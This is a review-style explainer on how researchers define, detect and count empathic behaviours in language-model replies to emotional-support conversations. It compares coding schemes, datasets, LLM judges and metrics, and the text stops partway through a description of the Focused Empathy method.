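# Empathic behaviours of language models in emotional support conversations

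## What counts as an empathic behaviour in a written reply?

In an emotional support conversation, one person, the seeker, describes a difficulty, and a supporter tries to ease the distress that comes with it. The supporter is increasingly a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to write by predicting text, rather than a friend, volunteer or counsellor. The LLM is usually instruction-tuned, which means developers have trained it further to follow requests and hold a conversation, as with the models behind ChatGPT. Model replies to distressed people tend to restate the problem, call the feeling understandable, express concern, console and advise. An empathic behaviour is any move of this kind that a reader can point to in the text.

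Studying behaviours avoids the dispute about whether a machine can have empathy, because whether a sentence gives advice or names a feeling does not depend on who or what wrote it. Many psychological theories define empathy by what goes on in the person who empathises, such as sharing another's feeling, taking their perspective or wanting to help. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, note that on such definitions a model without emotions cannot truly empathise, although people rate its replies as empathic.

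Suppose someone writes, "I failed my driving test again today, third time. I feel so stupid. All my friends can drive already." A typical reply from an instruction-tuned model might read as follows, where each sentence has a different purpose.

| Sentence of the reply | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry to hear that." | Empathic concern |
| "Failing a third time while your friends are already driving sounds humiliating." | Mirroring (restates the message, names a feeling) |
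| "Anyone would feel discouraged after that." | Validation |
| "From where you are, it must look as if everyone else found this easy." | Perspective-taking |
| "You are not stupid, and you will get there." | Consolation |
| "You could ask the examiner which faults cost you most and book a lesson on those." | Advice, a form of helping |

Some of these labels are debatable. The sentence about humiliation could count as perspective-taking because it shows an understanding of the seeker's position, and "you are not stupid" tries to change a belief as much as to comfort. Published schemes label such cases differently, so a figure for how often models "show concern" is hard to interpret without knowing which scheme produced it.

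### Five types of behaviour and where they come from

Psychologists commonly distinguish cognitive, affective and compassionate empathy. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks and feels. Affective empathy, also called emotional empathy, is sharing some of those feelings. Compassionate empathy adds the wish to help. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes affective empathy as automatic and cognitive empathy as controlled, and says that the two interact.

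These are kinds of inner process, too coarse for sorting sentences. Raamkumar and Loh (2024), in *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems*, used a finer list of five behaviour types to compare LLMs with older dialogue systems and with people:

- Mirroring is the automatic, unconscious imitation of another person's face, body language and tone of voice, which helps the imitator share the other's emotional state.
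- Empathic concern is a feeling of sympathy and care for someone in need.
- Consolation is giving comfort or support to someone in distress.
- Altruistic helping is helping another person without personal gain or reward.
- Perspective-taking is the cognitive skill of seeing the world as the other person sees it.

They also checked for judgemental and apathetic replies, as signs that empathy was missing.

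Raamkumar and Loh cite Yalçın and DiPaola (2019) for their list of five types. *Modeling Empathy* reviews attempts to build empathy into interactive agents and lists seven behaviours that researchers have used to define empathy: imitating movements, catching emotions, feeling concern, helping, understanding another's state, imagining another's thoughts, and projecting oneself into another's situation. These match the five types only loosely. One entry in the review is "consolidation behavior (altruistic helping)", where "consolidation" is probably a slip for "consolation", which appears later in the article. Raamkumar and Loh treat consolation and altruistic helping as separate types, so some overlap between them is to be expected.

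Much of this vocabulary comes from the study of animals. In *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2008) arranges empathy in three levels. The lowest is emotional contagion, in which one individual catches another's state, as when a flock takes off because one bird is startled, or a room of newborns cries because one of them started. The next is sympathetic concern, in which the individual also appraises the other's situation and tries to improve it. The highest is perspective-taking.

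Consolation is de Waal's best-documented case of sympathetic concern, which he defines narrowly as a bystander to a fight reassuring one of the fighters. For instance, a chimpanzee puts an arm around the loser. Bystanders approach victims more often than aggressors, and victims of serious attacks more often than victims of mild ones. Researchers who looked for the same behaviour in monkeys did not find it.

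De Waal and Stephanie Preston combined the levels into what they call the Russian-doll model. As Yalçın and DiPaola describe it, each layer depends on the ones inside it. Mirroring and contagion form the core. The middle layer adds control of one's own emotions and gives rise to concern and consolation, and the outer layer holds perspective-taking. In the core mechanism, set out in *Empathy* (2002), perceiving another's state activates the observer's own representations of that state, which then trigger bodily responses.

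The middle layer matters because contagion alone does not comfort the one in distress. De Waal describes infant rhesus monkeys that embrace, mount or pile on top of a screaming infant, apparently to calm themselves. Psychologists call this self-centred reaction personal distress and distinguish it from sympathy.

Some philosophers define empathy more narrowly than the layered model does. They require the observer to share the feeling, imagine the other's point of view and keep self and other distinct, which excludes contagion and sympathy. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, 2026) replaces the layers with a profile of several dimensions, including registering another's feelings, registering another's situation, and behavioural flexibility. These definitions don't settle how to label a sentence, but their differences explain why researchers studying "empathy" can count such different things.

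### What mirroring can mean in text

Mirroring is the hardest of the five types to apply to writing. It is defined as unconscious imitation of face, posture and voice, and a written reply has none of these. A reader also can't tell from the words whether any imitation in them was unconscious.

In text, the term has to mean something else, and it could mean at least three things. A reply can restate the message ("you failed for the third time"). It can name the emotion ("that sounds humiliating"). Or it can match the seeker's style by answering a clipped, bitter message with something equally short ("Ugh. Three times. That's brutal."). In practice, a reply can do one of these without another. For example, it can restate every detail of a furious message in smooth, complete sentences without matching its tone at all.

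Raamkumar and Loh do not choose between these readings. One of their proposed questions for human raters is whether the supporter is reacting emotionally or trying to mirror the seeker's emotions, which combines mirroring with simply expressing feeling. A high score for mirroring in a text study is best read as evidence that the reply reflects the seeker's feeling or situation in some way, not that the process described in the definition took place.

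The other types have a milder version of the same problem. Empathic concern is a feeling, perspective-taking is a skill, and helping is altruistic only if it has no selfish motive. A written reply shows only the outward signs: an expression of sympathy, a sentence that fits the seeker's point of view, an offer or advice.

### Three other ways to sort a reply

Several research groups have designed schemes specifically for text. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents EPITOME, a scheme developed with clinical psychologists for posts on peer-support forums. It classifies each of three "communication mechanisms" as absent, weak or strong in a reply. The paper's examples of these mechanisms are all replies to a person who is about to have an anxiety attack.

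An emotional reaction expresses warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" is weak because it only hints at the emotion, while "I feel really sad for you" is strong. An interpretation communicates an understanding of the seeker's feelings or experiences. "I understand how you feel" is weak, while "This must be terrifying" and an account of the supporter's own anxiety attacks are both strong. An exploration asks about what the seeker has left unsaid. "What happened?" is weak, while "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong. A reply that only gives advice or only states facts counts as containing no empathy. The scheme measures expressed empathy, which may differ from the empathy a seeker perceives, as Sharma and colleagues point out.

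Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, started from counselling instead. They adapted the helping skills theory of the psychologist Clara Hill into eight support strategies:

- A question helps the seeker spell out the problem.
- Restatement or paraphrasing puts the seeker's statements more concisely.
- Reflection of feelings describes the seeker's emotions.
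- Self-disclosure offers a similar experience or a shared emotion.
- Affirmation and reassurance points to the seeker's strengths and encourages.
- Providing suggestions proposes a change without telling the seeker what to do.
- Information supplies facts, opinions or resources.
- "Others" takes in pleasantries and whatever is left.

Eight is not a natural number of strategies. *ESCoT* (2024) took six more from Hill's theory, among them summarising, imagery and homework assignments.

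Gueorguieva and colleagues have the most fine-grained scheme here, which labels phrases with ten "tactics". They built the list by reading replies and revising the categories, then grouped the tactics under three facets of empathy. Experience sharing covers emotional expression (the supporter's own reaction), empowerment (praise for the seeker's character or ability) and validation. Perspective-taking covers information, paraphrasing, self-disclosure and reappraisal (offering a different way to see the situation). Empathic concern covers advice, assistance (an offer of personal help) and questioning.

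Working with phrases lets a coder label parts of a sentence separately. One reply in the study, from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, answers a person whose losses in a video game lead to rage and self-harm. Its first sentence begins with "I'm really sorry to hear that", which is emotional expression, and then describes the rage, which is paraphrasing. In the next sentence, "It's understandable to" is validation, the words about enjoying the game are paraphrasing, and "it's concerning that" is emotional expression again. Most of the numbered tips that follow give advice and a reason for it, and the reason counts as information.

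The table sets the closest counterparts side by side. The matches are approximate, since none of the schemes was built to fit the others.

| Raamkumar and Loh: five types | Sharma and colleagues: three mechanisms | Liu and colleagues: eight strategies | Gueorguieva and colleagues: ten tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring, as far as text allows | Interpretation | Reflection of feelings; restatement or paraphrasing | Paraphrasing |
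| Empathic concern | Emotional reaction | No strategy of its own | Emotional expression |
| Consolation | Emotional reaction, often weak | Affirmation and reassurance | Validation; empowerment; reappraisal |
| Altruistic helping | None, if the reply only advises or informs | Providing suggestions; information | Advice; assistance; information |
| Perspective-taking | Interpretation | Restatement or paraphrasing; reflection of feelings; self-disclosure | Paraphrasing; self-disclosure |
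| No counterpart | Exploration | Question; others | Questioning |

### The same name for different things

"Empathic concern" is the most misleading term, because it has different meanings in different papers. Raamkumar and Loh use it to mean sympathy, as in "I'm so sorry." Gueorguieva and colleagues classify "I'm so sorry" as experience sharing and use "empathic concern" for advice, offers of help and questions, reasoning that concern moves people to help. They added this grouping after they finished coding, so their counts of individual tactics do not depend on it. But results for "empathic concern" in the two papers should not be compared by name alone, since they cover different behaviours.

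Whether advice counts as empathic depends on the classification scheme. If a model answers every message with only a list of suggestions, its replies contain no empathy under EPITOME but a great deal of empathic concern under the ten-tactic grouping.

"Exploration" also has two meanings. Sharma and colleagues use it to mean asking about the seeker's feelings and experiences, while Liu and colleagues use it for the opening stage of a conversation, in which supporters restate and reflect as well as ask. The meaning of "paraphrasing" varies too. Liu and colleagues have a separate strategy for describing feelings, whereas the ten-tactic version of paraphrasing covers both feelings and events.

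Different schemes can also give the same sentence different labels. "Everything will be fine" is a weak emotional reaction in EPITOME. The ten-tactic codebook classifies the nearly identical "Everything will be okay" as reappraisal, because it recasts the future. The sentence would most naturally count as affirmation and reassurance in the eight-strategy scheme, and as consolation among the five types. Findings are therefore easier to compare by specific behaviours, such as whether the reply named the feeling or asked a question, than by category names.

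### Two datasets behind much of the evidence

EmpatheticDialogues is the older of two collections of human conversations that recur throughout this research. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) gathered 24,850 conversations from 810 US crowdworkers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker picked an emotion word from a short list and wrote a few sentences about a time they had felt that way. That worker, the speaker, then told the story to another worker, the listener, who responded without seeing the emotion word or the description.

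The conversations are short, averaging 4.31 messages of about 15 words each. They cover 32 emotions in roughly equal shares. These include "afraid" and "devastated", but many are pleasant, such as "proud", "joyful" and "grateful", so a good share of the listeners' replies are congratulations. The listeners were also following instructions to show empathy, according to *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (2020).

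*Empathetic Conversational Systems* (2022) counted 26 studies that had used EmpatheticDialogues for evaluation. This wide use matters because, as Raamkumar and Loh complain, such datasets don't mark how empathic each reply is, so a system trained on them learns from weak and strong examples alike. When a study reports that models beat "human responses" on EmpatheticDialogues, those responses came from crowdworkers writing a line or two to a stranger.

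ESConv, the dataset that Liu and colleagues released with their eight strategies, is closer to actual support. It holds 1,053 conversations averaging 29.8 messages each, also between crowdworkers. Seekers chose a problem from a list: ongoing depression, a job crisis, a breakup, trouble with friends or academic pressure. About three quarters of the conversations concerned a problem the seeker had at the time. Supporters had to pass a training course, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants did. Supporters labelled their own messages by selecting a strategy before writing each one, and reviewers later made corrections.

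The course divided a conversation into three stages. In exploration, the supporter finds out what is wrong; in comforting, they offer understanding and reassurance; and in action, they help the seeker decide what to do. Supporters could depart from this order. Hill's middle stage was "insight", in which the helper reinterprets the person's behaviour and feelings. Liu and colleagues replaced it with comforting because they judged reinterpretation too difficult and risky for untrained supporters.

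Supporters do change strategies as a conversation moves from exploration to comforting to action. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, sorted excerpts from ESConv by stage. Questions made up 24.8% of supporter moves in exploration and 7.0% in action, while suggestions rose from 8.4% to 24.4%. Affirmation and reassurance rose from 7.6% in exploration to 24.1% in comforting and stayed high afterwards. Conversations in EmpatheticDialogues have four or five messages, which leaves little room for such a progression.

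Seekers in ESConv rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.04 before the conversation to 2.14 after it. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that the support worked, but improvement was also one of their criteria for choosing which conversations to keep. ESConv is therefore a reasonable source of good examples, but its ratings can't be used to estimate how much such conversations help in general.

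### Finetuning and instruction tuning

Both datasets are used to train and test language models. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large, mostly unsorted collection. Finetuning then trains it further on a narrower set of examples, so that its output becomes more like them. Rashkin and colleagues pretrained models to predict replies in 1.7 billion Reddit conversations and then finetuned them on EmpatheticDialogues.

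The arithmetic is the same at both steps. Given the conversation so far, x, and a reply y made up of the words y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, training adjusts the model to raise the probability

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If the examples are consoling, the model learns that consoling words are probable after a sad message, even though the formula has no term for empathy. Liu and colleagues also tried a version in which the model first predicts a strategy, s, and then writes a reply to fit it. This multiplies the product by P(s | x) and conditions every later term on s. The dedicated empathetic dialogue systems of roughly 2019 to 2023 are small models finetuned in such ways for this one purpose.

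Instruction tuning is finetuning on many kinds of requests, each paired with a good answer. Developers often follow it with training on people's judgements of which answer is better. The resulting model can attempt a task from a description alone. Gueorguieva and colleagues instructed their models to act as a peer supporter and write an appropriate, empathic response of 100 to 150 words, without giving them any support conversations to learn from. An instruction-tuned model can also be finetuned again. Raamkumar and Loh's comparison included the chat model Vicuna both as released and after finetuning on a sample of EmpatheticDialogues.

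## How are these behaviours detected and counted?

Researchers have to turn replies into numbers to compare a model before and after finetuning, or a model with a crowdworker. They do this in five main ways. The table illustrates the output of each with invented values for the six-sentence reply about the failed driving test.

| Method | Possible output |
|---|---|
| People mark phrases | Emotional expression, paraphrasing, validation, paraphrasing, reappraisal, empowerment, advice, in that order |
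| Trained classifiers | Emotional reaction 2, interpretation 2, exploration 0 |
| LLM judge answering yes or no | "Yes" for each of the five behaviour types |
| Sentence taggers | Sixty yes/no answers (six sentences, ten tactics) |
| Rubric scores from 1 to 5 | Validating emotions 5, encouraging elaboration 1, unsolicited advice 3, and so on |

### Marking phrases and training classifiers

Marking phrases by hand gives the most detail. In their first study, Gueorguieva and colleagues had human raters identify the phrases that expressed each tactic in 290 human-written and 303 model-written replies. The resulting sequences show how often each tactic occurs and where in the reply. When comparing sequences, they merged neighbouring phrases with the same tactic, so three tips in a row counted as one instance of advice.

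Marking replies by hand is slow and depends on a few readers' decisions about where a phrase ends and which label fits it. Gueorguieva and colleagues prompted an LLM to mark the 3,962 replies in their second study. The change of annotator may partly explain any difference in how common a tactic was between the two studies.

Trained classifiers are models that learn to reproduce human labels. Those built on EPITOME, the scheme for peer-support forums, score each of its three mechanisms as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). Researchers usually report the average score, which hides how the scores are distributed. An average of 1.0 for exploration could mean that every reply asked a vague question, or that half asked a specific one and the rest asked nothing.

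A classifier also reproduces the habits of the people who labelled its training data. Eight freelancers with up to an hour of training labelled the EPITOME replies, with one freelancer per reply. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rescore 50 of the publicly available replies. The freelancers had found strong interpretation in 50% of them, and the experts found it in 20%. A freelancer had rated the question "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" as strong exploration, but the experts rated it as weak because it was superficial and pushed the work of support back onto the seeker and their friends.

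### Asking a model about a whole reply or a single sentence

An LLM judge can detect a behaviour from an instruction alone. Raamkumar and Loh gave GPT-3.5 a conversation with eight candidate replies and asked it to answer only yes or no to whether each reply showed "empathetic concern". They repeated the question for each of the other behaviours. Each system's score is the percentage of its replies that got a "yes".

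The method takes little work but is coarse, because one consoling phrase gets the same "yes" as a paragraph of comfort. The published prompt names the behaviour without defining it, so the percentage for mirroring depends on how GPT-3.5 applies the term. The prompt also shows GPT-3.5 eight replies together, including one of its own, and a short reply may look worse beside a long one. Raamkumar and Loh left the comparison with human raters for later work.

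A sentence tagger checks whether a single sentence uses a particular tactic. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) built ten taggers, one per tactic, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta. Each tagger is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's output while the original weights stay fixed. It receives the sentence along with the full reply for context, and outputs 1 if the sentence uses the tactic or 0 if it doesn't. A sentence can get several tags. For example, the taggers marked "Do you think it is temporary and that it might improve with time?" as both questioning and reappraisal.

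Zhan and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.80 for the taggers. F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really contain the tactic, and recall is the share of sentences containing the tactic that the tagger flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 20 of 100 sentences validate the seeker's feelings, and a tagger flags 25 sentences, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25 = 0.60, its recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and its F1 is 0.67. The published figures are "macro" F1, which averages the F1 for recognising that a tactic is present with the F1 for recognising that it is absent. Absence is easier to get right because most sentences lack any given tactic. Here its F1 is 0.90, which brings the macro F1 to 0.78. A tagger can therefore score near 0.80 even when two in five of its flags are wrong.

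Accuracy also varies by tactic: 0.94 for questioning, 0.87 for advice, 0.82 for validation, 0.76 for paraphrasing and 0.59 for reappraisal. Counts of reappraisal from these taggers are therefore unreliable. Questions are easy to recognise from their form, but recognising reappraisal requires working out which belief the supporter wanted to change.

People wrote all 360 test sentences, although GPT-4 Turbo and Llama wrote 80% of the full set and the taggers were meant largely for model replies. The taggers may do better on model replies, since models phrase things more predictably, but the published scores don't measure this.

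### The six Lend an Ear dimensions

With a rubric, a judge rates the degree of a behaviour instead of answering yes or no. The rubric that recurs in recent work comes from Lend an Ear, a platform where people practise supporting an LLM that plays someone in trouble. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) used it to score 2,904 such conversations. The judge rates each dimension from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The examples below come from the version that Zhan and colleagues gave their judge.

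| Dimension | Example | Effect on the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | "You must be so angry" | Raises it |
| Encouraging elaboration | "What makes you feel this way?" | Raises it |
| Demonstrating understanding | "I hear how disappointing this setback is for you" | Raises it |
| Unsolicited advice | "Get yourself a good night's sleep" | Lowers it |
| Self-oriented responding | "When this happened to me" | Lowers it |
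| Dismissing emotions | "Don't worry about it" | Lowers it |

In the practice experiment, the score was the sum of the three desirable ratings minus the sum of the three undesirable ones, so it could range from −12 to 12. Before coaching, people's scores ranged from −11 to 12. Zhan and colleagues reverse the undesirable ratings and average all six, so their scale runs from 1 to 5.

A score at the midpoint of either scale doesn't indicate moderate empathy. A supporter who types only "OK" would presumably get a 1 on every dimension, which works out as 0 on the first scale and 3 on the second. The human supporters in Zhan and colleagues' test conversations averaged 2.90. The six separate ratings are therefore more informative than the total.

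The rubric also lowers the score for sharing a similar experience and for giving advice the seeker didn't ask for, both of which the ten-tactic scheme counts as empathic. A reply can therefore use more of the scheme's tactics and get a lower score.

The dimensions also don't penalise validation that goes too far. Matthew Groh, a co-author of both Kumar papers, warns in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* about replies such as "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you". A judge could give that reply a 5 for validating emotions even if the seeker had behaved badly.

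### When LLM judges agree with experts

The best evidence on LLM judges is the reliability study by Kumar and colleagues, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026. They took 200 conversations, 50 from each of four collections:

- EmpatheticDialogues, limited to negative emotions such as sadness, fear and shame
- the public Reddit part of EPITOME
- Perceived Empathy, in which people described a difficult situation and a stranger wrote one reply
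- a pilot of Lend an Ear

Each collection had its own questions, 21 in total. The three experts, two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them, co-wrote the study. Each expert answered every question for the 50 conversations it applied to, which gave 1,050 answers per expert. The crowdworkers' 2,844 answers came mostly from the original datasets. The LLM judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their prompt contained examples of weak replies with better alternatives, three conversations already scored by experts, and the question. The three models performed similarly, so the main results use Gemini.

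Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of conversations that one rater scored i and the other j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two scored independently, each with their usual spread of scores. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the difference is squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

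Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the LLM and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its table of results supports 0.33.

| Question | Between experts | LLM and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploration (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
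| Self-oriented responding (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Emotional reaction (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
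| Interpretation (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agree about behaviours with clear signs in the text, such as asking questions and giving advice. They agree much less about whether a supporter has shown understanding or validated a feeling, two of the behaviours language models are best known for. A difference of a few points between two models on validation is hard to interpret because two specialists would often score the same transcript differently.

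The comparison between the LLM and the experts favours the LLM, which seems to do better on several of these hard questions. The expert column shows how closely individual experts agree with each other, while the LLM column shows how closely the model agrees with the median of all three experts, which is steadier than any one person's rating.

Dismissal is the most important exception in practice. The experts agreed moderately with each other about it, but agreement between the LLMs and the experts stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 with every model and prompt that Kumar and colleagues tried. A low dismissal score from an LLM judge is therefore weak evidence that a reply was not dismissive. In one conversation a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts read this as dismissive because it treats the seeker's trouble as something everyone has, but one crowdworker read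 it as validation.

The crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. But their ratings agreed more closely with the seekers' own, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect this is partly because seekers and crowdworkers both favour high scores. Either way, a judge that agrees with experts measures skill as experts define it.

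Two features of the design limit how far the result generalizes. The authors both wrote the guidance in the prompt and supplied the expert ratings, so some of the agreement came from that overlap. All the supporters were human, whereas researchers mostly use LLM judges to score models' replies.

The same caution applies to the judge that Zhan and colleagues used, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They had it score each supporter message separately, then averaged the scores over each conversation and compared the averages with the experts' ratings. The mean kappa was 0.58, as high as that between the two experts who agreed most, and the kappa for dismissal improved to 0.35. But this check used messages written by people, which averaged about 21 words, and it tested conversation averages, not the scores of single messages.

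Judges do worse when asked only how empathic a reply is. In *Scoring with Large Language Models*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked four OpenAI models to rate replies as bad, okay or good. The models matched human ratings 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Finetuning one model on the human ratings raised agreement to only 55%, which suggests that the ratings themselves were inconsistent. Adding definitions of 15 components of empathy to the prompt also helped.

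However, exact-match figures like these can't be compared with kappas. In the reliability study, the experts' F1 against the median expert rating averaged 64 out of 100 on EPITOME and 32 on Perceived Empathy, although their kappa was higher on Perceived Empathy. Perceived Empathy uses a seven-point scale and EPITOME a three-point one, and F1 counts a near miss as completely wrong.

### Long replies and the choice of count

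Even with a perfect detector, researchers must decide what to count. In a hypothetical example, three supporters each answer the same four seekers, and the detector correctly finds every validating phrase.

| Invented supporter | Words per reply | Validations in the four replies | Replies with any validation | Uses per reply | Uses per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | **100%** | 1.0 | 0.5 |
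| B | 100 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 75% | **1.5** | 1.5 |
| C | 20 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.5 | **2.5** |

Each supporter ranks first on a different measure. A always includes validation, B uses it most, and C devotes the largest share of a short message to it.

The same reversal happens with real replies. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, human writers with a psychology background used an average of 12.2 tactics per reply, and Llama 3.1 used 10.5. But the human replies averaged 234 words and the model's 147, so the people used about 5.2 tactics per 100 words and Llama used about 7.1.

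The share of replies with a behaviour is the measure most sensitive to length, and it is the one that a yes/no judge produces. If each sentence has probability p of containing the behaviour, and sentences are independent, a reply of n sentences contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If every sentence has the same 15% chance of consoling (p = 0.15), a two-sentence reply gets a "yes" 28% of the time, a ten-sentence reply 80% and a fifteen-sentence reply 91%. Real sentences are not independent, since supporters tend to put their sympathy at the start, but longer replies are still more likely to get a "yes". Listeners in EmpatheticDialogues kept their messages short, so a model that writes a paragraph has many more chances to get each "yes".

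Dividing counts by reply length does not fully correct for differences in length. A seeker may need to hear only once that their reaction is normal, but a long, thoughtful reply that says so once will have a lower rate per 100 words than a short reply that does the same. The fairest comparison is between replies of roughly equal length. Where that is impossible, a study should report both the share of replies that contain the behaviour and its rate per 100 words.

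### Why word overlap and questionnaires miss the behaviour

Before LLM judges, the usual automatic test was BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation. It checks how many of a reply's words and short word sequences also appear in a reference reply, here the one that a crowdworker happened to write. In its usual form,

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where p₁ is the share of the reply's single words found in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences and so on, and BP is a penalty for replies shorter than the reference.

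Word overlap with a reference reply doesn't measure empathy. Suppose a seeker writes that their grandmother has died and the reference reply is "Oh no, that's awful. Were you close?" The reply "Oh no, that's great. Were you close?" shares six of its seven words with the reference, while "I'm sorry for your loss. What was she like?" shares none. Long replies also score badly, because most of a 100-word reply can't appear in a 15-word reference.

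The BLEU scores that Raamkumar and Loh report are consistent with this. The dedicated systems, which were trained on EmpatheticDialogues, scored 0.024 to 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-3.5 and the two versions of Vicuna scored 0.009 to 0.012. The yes/no judge had ranked these two groups the other way round. BLEU favours the dedicated systems because it rewards replies that resemble those the crowdworkers wrote. Even the best scores are close to zero, as expected when there are many good ways to answer a sad message.

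Newer measures such as BERTScore compare meaning instead of exact words, but they also miss behaviours. Zhan and colleagues used BERTScore to compare consecutive messages by the same supporter. People scored 0.87 and models 0.86, although the taggers showed that the models repeated their tactics far more.

Psychological questionnaires fail for a different reason, because they rely on self-reports instead of observed behaviour. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave 11 language models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people how often 16 statements about their reactions to others apply to them. The models had to answer as if evaluating their own emotional experiences. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, against about 44.5 for psychology students. Williams and Rosman conclude that the models have low affective empathy, but they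 also note the weaknesses of self-report scales.

Five of the models scored exactly 0 out of 64, which would require the least empathic answer to all 16 statements. Even answering "never" throughout would give 32, because agreeing with half of the statements lowers the score. More likely, some models declined to answer and got no points for it.

The questionnaire records how a model describes itself. Developers often train models to say that they have no feelings, but a model that says this can still name and validate a seeker's feelings in nearly every reply, as GPT-4o did in a study by Gueorguieva and colleagues. Self-description is also a poor guide to what people write. In the Lend an Ear experiment with 968 participants, Kumar and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more empathic were no better at expressing empathy in their messages.

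## How did the first instruction-tuned models compare with dedicated systems and with people?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers had already spent several years building small systems solely to reply empathically to messages from the EmpatheticDialogues dataset. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 compared general-purpose models with these dedicated systems, and two also included the dataset's original replies, written by crowdworkers. The general-purpose models mostly did better, although nearly all of them were given only a written instruction and sometimes a few examples. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the other models tested are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

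### Four systems built for empathy

Raamkumar and Loh's comparison included four dedicated systems. The simplest is a retrieval model, which picks its reply from the crowdworkers' messages in the training data. Rashkin and colleagues built it from two encoders, networks that turn text into a list of numbers (a vector). One encodes the conversation so far as hₓ, the other encodes each candidate reply as h_y, and the model chooses the candidate with the largest dot product, hₓ · h_y. During training, it processed 512 conversations at a time and learned to match each one with its real reply instead of the other 511. The replies are fluent because people wrote them, but they come from other conversations and may not fit the current one. For example, a version without finetuning answered a parent whose son had failed his exams with "I hope you could pull your grade up!"

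KEMP adds general knowledge, on the theory that people often leave their emotions unstated. In *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2020), Li, Li and colleagues describe how it looks up the content words of a conversation in ConceptNet, a database of 3.1 million concepts and the links between them, such as the link from "birthday" to "happy". It keeps the concepts with the strongest emotional charge. To calculate the charge, it uses a dictionary that rates 20,000 English words for valence V (from 0, negative, to 1, positive) and arousal A (from 0, calm, to 1, excited):

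intensity = √((V − ½)² + (A/2)²), rescaled to run from 0 to 1

A word gets a high value if it is very pleasant, very unpleasant or very exciting. "Nice", with V = 0.93 and A = 0.442, gets 0.48 before rescaling. KEMP joins up to ten such concepts to the words of the conversation in a graph, predicts which of 32 emotions the speaker has, and writes a reply word by word, sometimes copying a word from the graph. One speaker who was afraid of heights had gone skydiving. KEMP found "danger" and "scared" among the related concepts and replied, "I would have been so scared." An older system replied, "I am sure it was a lot of fun." But the added knowledge raised KEMP's accuracy at recognising emotions only from 38.8% to 39.3%.

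Focused Empathy tries to respond to the cause of the emotion. If someone says they got a gift from a friend on their last vacation, a good reply picks up on the gift or the friend and leaves the vacation alone, as Kim, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes*, point out. To find the cause, they trained a model to write a situation for a given emotion and then ran it backwards with Bayes' rule. A word w is a likely cause of emotion e if e makes the word much more probable than other emotions do:

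P(e | w) ≈ P(w | e) / Σ P(w | e′)

The sum covers e and two emotions that fit the message badly, and each probability also depends on the words before w. Next, the method makes decoy messages by replacing the cause words, so that "I was sick from the flu" might become "I was laughing from the relief". An existing dialogue model then writes the reply, but the method changes the probability of each next word u to something proportional to

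L(c | u)^α × S(u | c)

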